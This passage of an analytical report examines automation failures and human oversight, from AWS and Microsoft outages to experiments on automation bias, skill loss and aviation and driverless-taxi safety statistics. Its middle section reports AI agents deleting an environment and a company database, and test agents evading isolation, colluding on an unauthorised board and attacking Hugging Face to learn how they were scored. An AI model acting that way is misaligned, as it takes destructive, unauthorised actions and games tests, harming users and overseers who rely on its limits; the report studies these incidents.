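Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes, and customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m. The full outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, nearly twelve of them after DynamoDB had recovered.

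The delay began with EC2, which rents out virtual computers. Machines already being rented kept running, but to start new ones, EC2 needed an up-to-date agreement, or lease, with each physical server, and renewing a lease required DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. When it came back, the program that manages the servers tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The simulated cooling devices that all started together after a ten-minute interruption behaved in much the same way. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the managing program machine by machine, and by 5:28 they had restored all the leases.

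New virtual computers could then start, but the program that connected them to the network had its own backlog. Load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers and regularly check which ones are working, tested new machines before their network connections were ready. Healthy machines failed the check, went out of service and came back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the checking system, which began to take whole groups of working machines out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the errors.

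Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers also could not open support cases, although AWS had prepared for that problem. The support site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to ignore a supporting system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system gave wrong responses, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. A wrong response, like that of the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, is harder to plan for than a missing one.

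AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once, which would loosen the coupling between parts of the system.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticises AWS's summary for overlooking why the outage took so long to resolve. AWS explains which queues filled and when, but says much less about whether other engineers could have emptied them faster. The Register, a technology news site, claimed that the staff who knew the systems best had left the company. If so, the organisation as a whole had lost skill, but testing the claim would require staffing records and recovery times from earlier outages.

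### Agents with permission to make changes

Unlike the address automation at AWS, which followed fixed rules, an AI agent chooses its own steps. This makes it harder to establish afterwards whether the agent, its user or whoever set its permissions made the mistake.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 after its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* says that, according to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least one other outage.

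In an unusually sharp public reply, Amazon attributed the disruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's statement that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. In Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". Its position may have shifted, because TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the company described "incidents", in the plural, as user error.

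The two accounts of the December disruption are compatible. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and somebody may also have given it more access than it should have had. By saying "not AI", Amazon assumes that an event has only one cause, as Babcock & Wilcox did when it blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. Merton's more useful test is whether the disruption would have happened if an engineer with the same access had done the job by hand. An engineer could have deleted the environment too, but might have been less likely to consider it. Amazon could find out by comparing how often agents and engineers with equal access make destructive changes. In a separate post about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, which is at least a reason to look at permissions first.

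AI incident databases don't settle the dispute. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two outages and calls the tool's actions "central", contrary to Amazon's account. But the summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. It probably repeats the same newspaper story rather than independently confirming it.

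The evidence is even thinner for PocketOS, a software company whose founder reported in April 2026 that an AI agent had deleted its database. He would know that the data was gone, and he had little to gain by inventing the loss. His explanation of the cause is less reliable, because his company chose the agent and connected it to the database, and blaming the agent makes that choice look better. The agent's log, its permissions and a statement from the companies that supplied the software could each help check his account.

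Outside investigators did examine the largest of these incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) the following month. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the roughly 1,200 agents in the test from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

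The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to its own technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

Isolating agents, like keeping redundant components independent, makes them less likely to all fail together. If 1,200 agents work separately, a trick that one of them finds stays with that agent. Once they can exchange messages, all of them can use it, so one agent finding a way around a rule can lead to hundreds doing the same. This was a single test, so it can't establish how often agents would coordinate like this, but it does show that we can't assume they won't.

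### November 2026

By autumn 2026, AI models were finding security flaws in software faster than companies could fix them. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model had found more than ten thousand. Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Each repair changes a working system, and a hurried repair may break something else.

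Several large American systems failed within six days. Microsoft's e-mail went down on 12 November, air traffic control communications on the 13th, services at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines on the 16th, and those at Apple and the National Security Agency on the 17th. Many people suspected a cyberattack or rogue AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, denied that the outages were an attack. In the Los Angeles Times article *'It's not fine'* (2026), he blames them on many organisations patching and upgrading old systems.

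Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, gives the most detailed explanation. It attributes the company's outage to a defect in Windows that affected a configuration used for its e-mail service. A change in July had introduced the defect, which lay dormant for more than three months until three ordinary conditions coincided: some servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the e-mail servers, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft maintains that its servers would have handled all three conditions without the defect.

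As servers stopped responding, an automatic system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. If 80% of servers stop and traffic stays the same, each remaining server receives five times its usual load. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores.

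The main outage lasted almost 24 hours. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and that some staff went back to paper records. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for controlling aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The FAA first said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. On 30 November its contractor L3Harris attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct network traffic. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the company also said switching one circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made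 the problem worse. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* notes that the FAA had not independently confirmed this.

Neither explanation involves a rushed patch for a flaw that AI had found. That claim concerns the banks and the NSA, and it became public through a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that such patches caused the week's outages. The excerpt in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) shows that the story rested on three sources. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also told Forlini that badly applied patches had played a part in the NSA and bank outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) and *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (Protos, 2026) record that the organisations' own public statements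 were vaguer.

| Organisation | Cause it gave publicly | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A dormant defect and three ordinary conditions; no attack and no AI tools | Some experts see an ordinary cascading failure |
| FAA | A flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment | L3Harris: incompatible routers |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Warner's office: badly applied patches at banks |
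| NSA | "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" | Warner's office and the Washington Sun's sources: patches for flaws found by AI |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | Protos: pilots reported losing aircraft data |

The vague statements are consistent with the patch explanation, since maintenance can include patching and a bad patch is a software bug, but they don't confirm it. Some headlines went much further. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes people overloading their own systems with updates, not AI causing the outages directly.

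People who accept the patch explanation disagree about what it means. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that it was "a failure of implementation". An AI tool finds a flaw in seconds, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not which other systems the patch will affect. If he is right, companies could prevent most of these outages by testing patches better and working out which systems depend on each other.

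Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems, and he compares patching to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses. The comparison is imperfect, because a highway department announces a closure and arranges a diversion, while a bad patch can cause an outage without warning. His forecast could be wrong if each new AI model finds flaws that the last one missed.

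Steinhauer describes two problems, too many patches and too little time to test them. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that applies 100 patches in a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and a bank that applies 2,000 has about an 86% chance, even if it tests each one just as carefully. Rushing would also raise the risk of each patch. Better testing, as Shah wants, reduces that risk, but it also slows patching and leaves known flaws open to attackers for longer. Weighing the risk of outages against the risk of attacks requires estimating how many attacks the patches prevent.

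Other experts disagreed about whether the outages had a common cause. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they had very little in common and that cascading failures have happened for decades. T.J. Marlin, the head of an AI security company, thought a coincidence on this scale was "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. The explanations from Microsoft and L3Harris support Fong-Jones's view, at least for those two failures. The month was also not clearly exceptional. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, had its busiest week in a year but logged only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

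The failures could still be connected in a weaker way, through reduced testing of changes. Microsoft's failure began with a change to its servers, the FAA's became worse after a change to a circuit, and if Warner's office is right, the NSA and the banks were changing their software too. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, told Walker that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and tests to move faster. This is the drift that Rasmussen described, and it could cause several failures in the same month without any shared fault. Confirming this would require records of how much testing these organisations did before and after the rush to patch began.

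### How far to trust a company's own account

Companies are most reliable about the sequence of events, because they have the logs, their engineers need an accurate account to repair the fault, and large customers can check some of the times against their own records. Admissions that embarrass a company also deserve particular weight, because it has little reason to invent them. AWS, for example, admitted that it lacked a recovery procedure, and Microsoft admitted that it had tested on the wrong machines.

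A company's early statements and its view of who was to blame deserve less trust. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI" before publishing a full account of the cause. Its final report upheld that statement, but its first explanation, a problem during a network upgrade, was much less complete than the later one. L3Harris at first said little more than that it took the disruption seriously and had finished over 70% of the move to fibre, and it did not mention the routers for 17 days.

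Companies also decide which incidents to describe. AWS promises a public summary when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers. The disruption involving Kiro could easily fall short of that standard, since Amazon says it affected one tool in one region. The public learned of it two months later from a newspaper's sources. Like accident reports, published summaries therefore overrepresent faults that spread widely, and a researcher who relied on them would probably undercount small mistakes by AI agents.

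A regulator with legal powers can obtain details that a company would be reluctant to publish. The SEC's order against Knight recorded an earlier $7.5 million loss, gaps in the firm's written procedures and a defective certificate signed by its chief executive. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in what it called its first case under the market access rule. The order was meant to establish that Knight had broken that rule, and an investigator looking for violations will naturally dwell on missing controls.

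News summaries are no substitute for these documents. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a digest of a Guardian article, dates the air traffic failure to 12 November and attributes it to a single faulty router in Arkansas. The FAA dates it to the 13th, and L3Harris attributes it to a conflict between two types of router. L3Harris has an interest in that explanation, because it makes the failure partly a matter for the router manufacturer. The company has asked the manufacturer for a software change but has not named it, so outsiders cannot ask the manufacturer whether it agrees.

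## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Experimenters can have one group supervise a machine and another do the same job by hand, and can choose when the machine fails. The comparison indicates how the supervisors would have coped without the automation, which incident reports cannot show. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used this method to test Bainbridge's prediction that people stop watching a machine that usually works.

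### Missing what the machine misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they called the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low; for others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

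After about 20 minutes, people supervising a system with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied in reliability. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. People may settle into a habit once a machine becomes predictable, and start checking again when its behaviour changes.

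When people's only task was to watch for malfunctions, they were very efficient at catching the ones the system missed, and the system's reliability made no difference. So they could see the malfunctions, and in the main experiment they were presumably attending to the steering and the fuel instead.

A person doing three tasks at once has to neglect one of them at any moment, and it may be sensible to neglect the one a machine is also doing. Calling this complacency requires a standard for how often the person should have checked the automated task. The number of missed malfunctions is not such a standard, because even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some.

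### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It leads people to miss problems that the aid did not report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice even when better information is available (errors of commission).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each made eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red.

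Half the students had an aid that displayed a message about each event and the action to take. Out of 100 events, it displayed nothing for six and the wrong action for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed the aid's wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

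The aid gave the right advice 94% of the time, but participants guessed 82%, so overrating it does not explain why they stopped looking at the gauges. People can apparently stop checking even when they think a machine is mediocre. The aid also did not free participants to do other things better, since their joystick work did not improve and they found the session just as difficult.

In the experiment, students with the automated aid responded correctly to more events overall than students who relied only on their instruments, at 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, and on those the aided students made 83 correct responses and the unaided students 72, a gain that Skitka's *Automation* summary calls modest. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided group did better, which is true of the events that the aid failed to report. Aviation Today's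 *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also said that the unaided volunteers had responded far better, and treated the experiment as an alarming sign about modern cockpits.

The aid's value therefore depends on how often it fails and how much the failures matter. When it was right, it made a correct response about 13 percentage points more likely. When it failed, it made a correct response about 52 points less likely, assuming that the unaided students got credit for all six wrong-advice events, as their total implies. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. At the actual failure rate of 12%, it would also stop helping if a mistake on an event where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, which could easily be the case in a real cockpit.

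Professional experience, such as a pilot's, does not seem to prevent the problems seen in students. According to a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

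In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors, chosen at random. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial shows that the course did not enable doctors to filter out bad advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

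### The lumberjack effect

How much harm an automated aid does when it fails may depend on its degree of automation. A collision-avoidance aid, for example, might only show pilots nearby aircraft, or it might instruct them to climb. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

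The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them wrote the meta-analysis with another researcher.

The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment. Doing the job by hand always ranked lowest. A system ranked higher if it acted more freely within one of the four stages (sensing, analysing, deciding and acting), automated a later stage, or automated more stages. This method could not rank a system that analysed information with great freedom against one that gave only tentative advice on what to do, but none of the experiments compared two such systems.

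They then ranked people's results in each experiment, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 would mean results always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
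|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload was weak, and in two experiments people reported a much higher workload with more automation. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The averages describe only how consistently results rose or fell, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how much worse an operator will do after a failure.

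The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers suggested that people remember a situation better when they had to choose what to do about it. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure has very little support.

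In one of the 18 experiments, at the University of Michigan, people learned to steer a simulated NASA robot arm past obstacles, which was hard because they had to combine the views from three cameras. Some steered with no help, some followed a guide line, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked throughout several hours of practice and the first six trials. On the seventh trial, it had the wrong coordinates, the line led into a table, and the proximity warning failed.

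Wickens reports that the autopilot group had been the fastest and most accurate, but coped worst when the coordinates were wrong. The guide line helped less, but did little harm when it was wrong. People who saw the line still had to move the arm themselves, so they had more reason to notice where it was going.

Wickens thinks a designer can sometimes keep the benefit of automation and avoid most of the harm by showing people the information the machine is using. He describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, in which an automated aid advised 48 people with air traffic control experience on how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one. People with only the usual map-like radar display, which shows height poorly, often failed to prevent the conflict. Those who also had a display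 showing the aircraft from the side did much better, and this side view helped slightly even when the advice was right.

The extra display might have helped people avoid conflicts regardless of what the aid did, which would still make it a good display. The experiment did not include a failure of less extensive automation, so, as Wickens acknowledges, it did not fully test whether the display removes the lumberjack effect.

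### The dispute over real plants

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the four experiments that had used people who weren't students. More automation improved routine performance in one, with airline pilots, made no difference in two, and made performance worse in the fourth. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over after a failure, and it found no effect. So when the meta-analysis appeared, no experiment of this kind had shown that failures harm experts' performance more when the system is more automated.

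Jamieson and Skraaning ran their own experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures without computer help and with three versions of a computer system that did different amounts of the work. During the experiment, a valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and their awareness of the situation seemed to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded in their 2019 paper that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

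Wickens and colleagues replied the following year that this was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice, whereas in this experiment the valve failed while the computer system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something fails.

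They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. The operators had to say how important various plant readings were at that moment, which an experienced operator could do from general knowledge. The operators at Three Mile Island would have known that the valve mattered, but they did not know it was open.

With only eight crews in each group, the experiment could not rule out a real difference. If one crew had mishandled the valve with little automation and three had with a lot, the gap could easily have been chance. The operators' own ratings also showed that they felt more out of touch with the plant as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

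The reply shows convincingly what the experiment failed to test, but it does not supply the missing evidence about experts, and Wickens and his colleagues accept that the question remains open. The nuclear experiment is still useful evidence about a common situation, in which the plant breaks but the automation keeps working. It does not support the idea that more automation makes operators worse at handling such failures.

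Even if the lumberjack effect is real, designers may find it hard to apply, because using it to choose between two cockpits requires knowing which is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation review of airlines that had written their policies around fixed levels of automation. Several of the airlines abandoned this approach because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that do not fit on a single scale from less to more automated.

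### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars have given researchers many more people who supervise automation to study. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies that compared partly automated driving with ordinary driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and about half of the studies took place on real roads.

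Overall, drivers had about the same mental workload with the system on as with it off, but they looked away from the road more when it was on. This difference was about half a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call medium-sized, and it appeared both in simulators and on the road.

The drivers also spent more time on other tasks, such as using a phone, but almost all of this effect came from three groups in simulators. In the seven groups on real roads, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger, so they have less reason to put the phone down. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with unremarkable results on workload and other tasks had gone unpublished. They found no such signs for studies of looking away, so that result is the most reliable of the three.

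Drivers who look away more do not necessarily crash more, because the risk depends partly on how long each glance lasts. A driver who checks the dashboard for half a second on an empty motorway takes little risk. US guidelines for in-car devices treat a single glance of more than two seconds as distracting. In two seconds, the car in Tempe, at 44 mph, would have covered about 129 feet (39 m). An increase in the average time spent looking away could come from many short glances or a few very long ones.

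Some of the studies suggest that drivers become less careful as they get used to partial automation. In two, drivers with experience of it did more things unrelated to driving while it was on. In another, drivers handled their phones more with the system on, but only in the later part of the four-week study. The experienced drivers in the first two studies may have been more willing to take their eyes off the road even before they bought such a car. The four-week study had only ten drivers, but it followed the same ones throughout, so differences between people cannot explain its result.

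### Which skills people lose

Losing a skill may take years, whereas attention can lapse within minutes, and no airline would stop half its pilots from practising so that researchers could measure the decline. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) instead tested sixteen airline pilots who had already spent years with automation. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on.

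The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

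Bainbridge's best-known example of lost skill is the operator whose temperature adjustments overshoot. The pilots' results suggest that this kind of manual skill may last longer than the ability to work out what is going on. If so, an airline that has its pilots occasionally fly by hand with the map and all the other aids still working may be practising the skill that needs it least. The evidence is not strong, because nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, and some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map.

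Trials of AI assistance avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets help, though they mostly study people who are learning a skill for the first time. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks in the practice sessions by 48%, and the hints version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hints version scored about the same.

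A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that the chatbot was working well. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that ran smoothly while their operators lost their skills.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want a bad result. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

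The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs when supervising an AI agent. But the quiz measured what people had learned in about an hour. Programmers who use the library every week might catch up, or they might keep asking the assistant and never learn the library.

None of these trials shows that people lose a skill they already have. The closest evidence on AI is a non-randomized study that compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced.

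### Two hours in a laboratory, twenty years in a control room

The students in Skitka's experiment saw the aid fail about every six minutes, while an operator in a well-run plant might see a failure every few years. Experimenters can hardly avoid this difference. Parasuraman and his colleagues observed 40 people for two hours each, or 80 hours in total. If their automation had failed once in 10,000 hours, they would have needed to run the experiment 125 times, on average, to see one failure.

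Staging failures often enough to count them probably changes how people behave. Each failure that people notice reminds them to keep checking, so they may check a machine that has worked for ten years even less than experiments suggest. Experiments could also err in the opposite direction, because a student with a few minutes' training and nothing at stake may follow bad advice that a nuclear operator would question. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a safety calculation should not use 41% as the chance that an operator will miss a fault.

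Experiments are better at comparing designs. If a side view of the aircraft helps people catch bad advice in a simulator, it will probably also help in a real control room, even if the percentages are different. The Michigan experiment, with its single failure after hours of good service, comes closer to real conditions than one with a failure every few minutes. But each person can be surprised only once, so the researchers get one result from several hours of a volunteer's time.

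Airports test screeners' attention over years of ordinary work with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A plant could do something similar by displaying a harmless false reading a few times a year and recording how long the operator takes to question it. Operators would know that such tests happened and would probably watch more closely because of them. If so, the results would overstate how attentive operators are at plants without tests, but the tests might make the plant that ran them safer.

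## Accident and performance statistics from systems in use

Experiments can show that supervisors overlook a machine's mistakes, but not whether a workplace becomes more dangerous when it automates. To find out, researchers need to know how much harm occurs and how much people use the system. Airlines have some of the longest records of both.

### Airline accidents

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts commercial jets into four generations, each more automated than the one before. Its accident rates are ten-year averages.

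| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, warnings of high ground | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that pass on the pilot's commands and block dangerous ones | 0.04 | 2025 |

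The most automated aircraft have the best safety record, which suggests that the harmful effects of automation do not simply accumulate. Airbus also finds fewer total accidents in each decade than in the one before, even though airline flights more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2025, to 35.2 million a year. Pilots may still have become worse at taking over from the autopilot, as Bainbridge's argument implies, but if so, other improvements have more than offset this.

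Automation is only one of those improvements. The first generation's rate is about 60 times the fourth's, but the two figures are more than 40 years apart. Over that period, air traffic control improved, and training crews to work as a team became standard practice at airlines in the 1980s. Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture.

Comparing third- and fourth-generation aircraft is fairer, because both were flying in the same ten years, under the same rules and air traffic controllers. The fourth generation's accident rate was still less than one-third that of the third generation. However, newer aircraft also have newer engines and airframes, and the airlines that can afford them may have better-trained crews and fly to better-equipped airports.

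The computers in fourth-generation aircraft are meant to stop pilots from losing control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal accidents of that kind are 91% less frequent than in the third generation, with none in the last decade. Fatal accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway fell by only 60%. Better airlines and airports would probably have reduced both kinds, so the larger fall in loss-of-control accidents suggests that the computers helped. A stronger test would compare the two generations on the same routes within the same airlines.

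Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Two of its choices also favour the newest aircraft. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 in India, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not settled the cause. It counts the 737 MAX as a third-generation aircraft, so the two MCAS crashes do not affect the fourth generation's rate. But the fourth generation has presumably made well over 100 million flights in the past ten years, so adding all three crashes would raise its rate by less than 0.03 per million flights, leaving it at about half the third generation's.

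### Counts without a denominator

Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) lists 26 accidents and incidents involving automation. In the earliest, near Miami in 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 was preoccupied with a landing gear problem. A light push on the control wheel switched off the system holding their altitude, nobody heard the warning, and the aircraft crashed. In the latest, at San Francisco in 2013, a pilot unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control during an approach.

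Seven of the 26 cases in Gawron's list involved the Airbus A320, more than any other type, although the A320 belongs to the generation of aircraft with the lowest accident rate. The list doesn't include numbers of flights, so readers can't convert its counts into accident rates. The cases are also examples rather than a complete record. All but two date from 1996 or earlier, probably because the list draws heavily on a government report from that year, so the scarcity of later cases isn't evidence that automation became safer.

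Even a complete count of accidents involving automation could mislead. Suppose an old fleet has 100 accidents in ten million flights, five of them involving automation, and a new fleet has 20 in ten million flights, ten of them involving automation. The new fleet has twice as many accidents involving automation, and their share of all accidents has risen from 5% to 50%, but its overall accident rate is 80% lower.

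A list of cases is more useful for finding a mistake that people keep making. In 1990 an A320 pilot approaching San Diego meant to descend at an angle of 3.0 degrees but set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute. He caught the error, but only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude. Two years later an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, and the evidence suggests that its crew had set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. A designer can see from these cases that the two settings are too easy to confuse, even without knowing how often pilots confuse them.

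*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used NTSB records from 1983 to 1999 to test whether automation and mechanical problems were statistically related to the total number of accidents. Mechanical problems made a significant contribution, but automation problems did not. The analysis apparently had only 16 yearly totals to work with, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It also relied on investigators to recognise when automation had played a part.

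### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis share their streets with human drivers, which makes it easier to compare the two. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own calculation, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

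These percentages depend on the human baseline. Waymo's researchers calculated it from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same cities. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes, because a federal study had estimated that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

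The human baseline also explains most of the variation between cities. Human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. San Francisco may be harder to drive in, or its police may record more minor injuries. Even so, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix.

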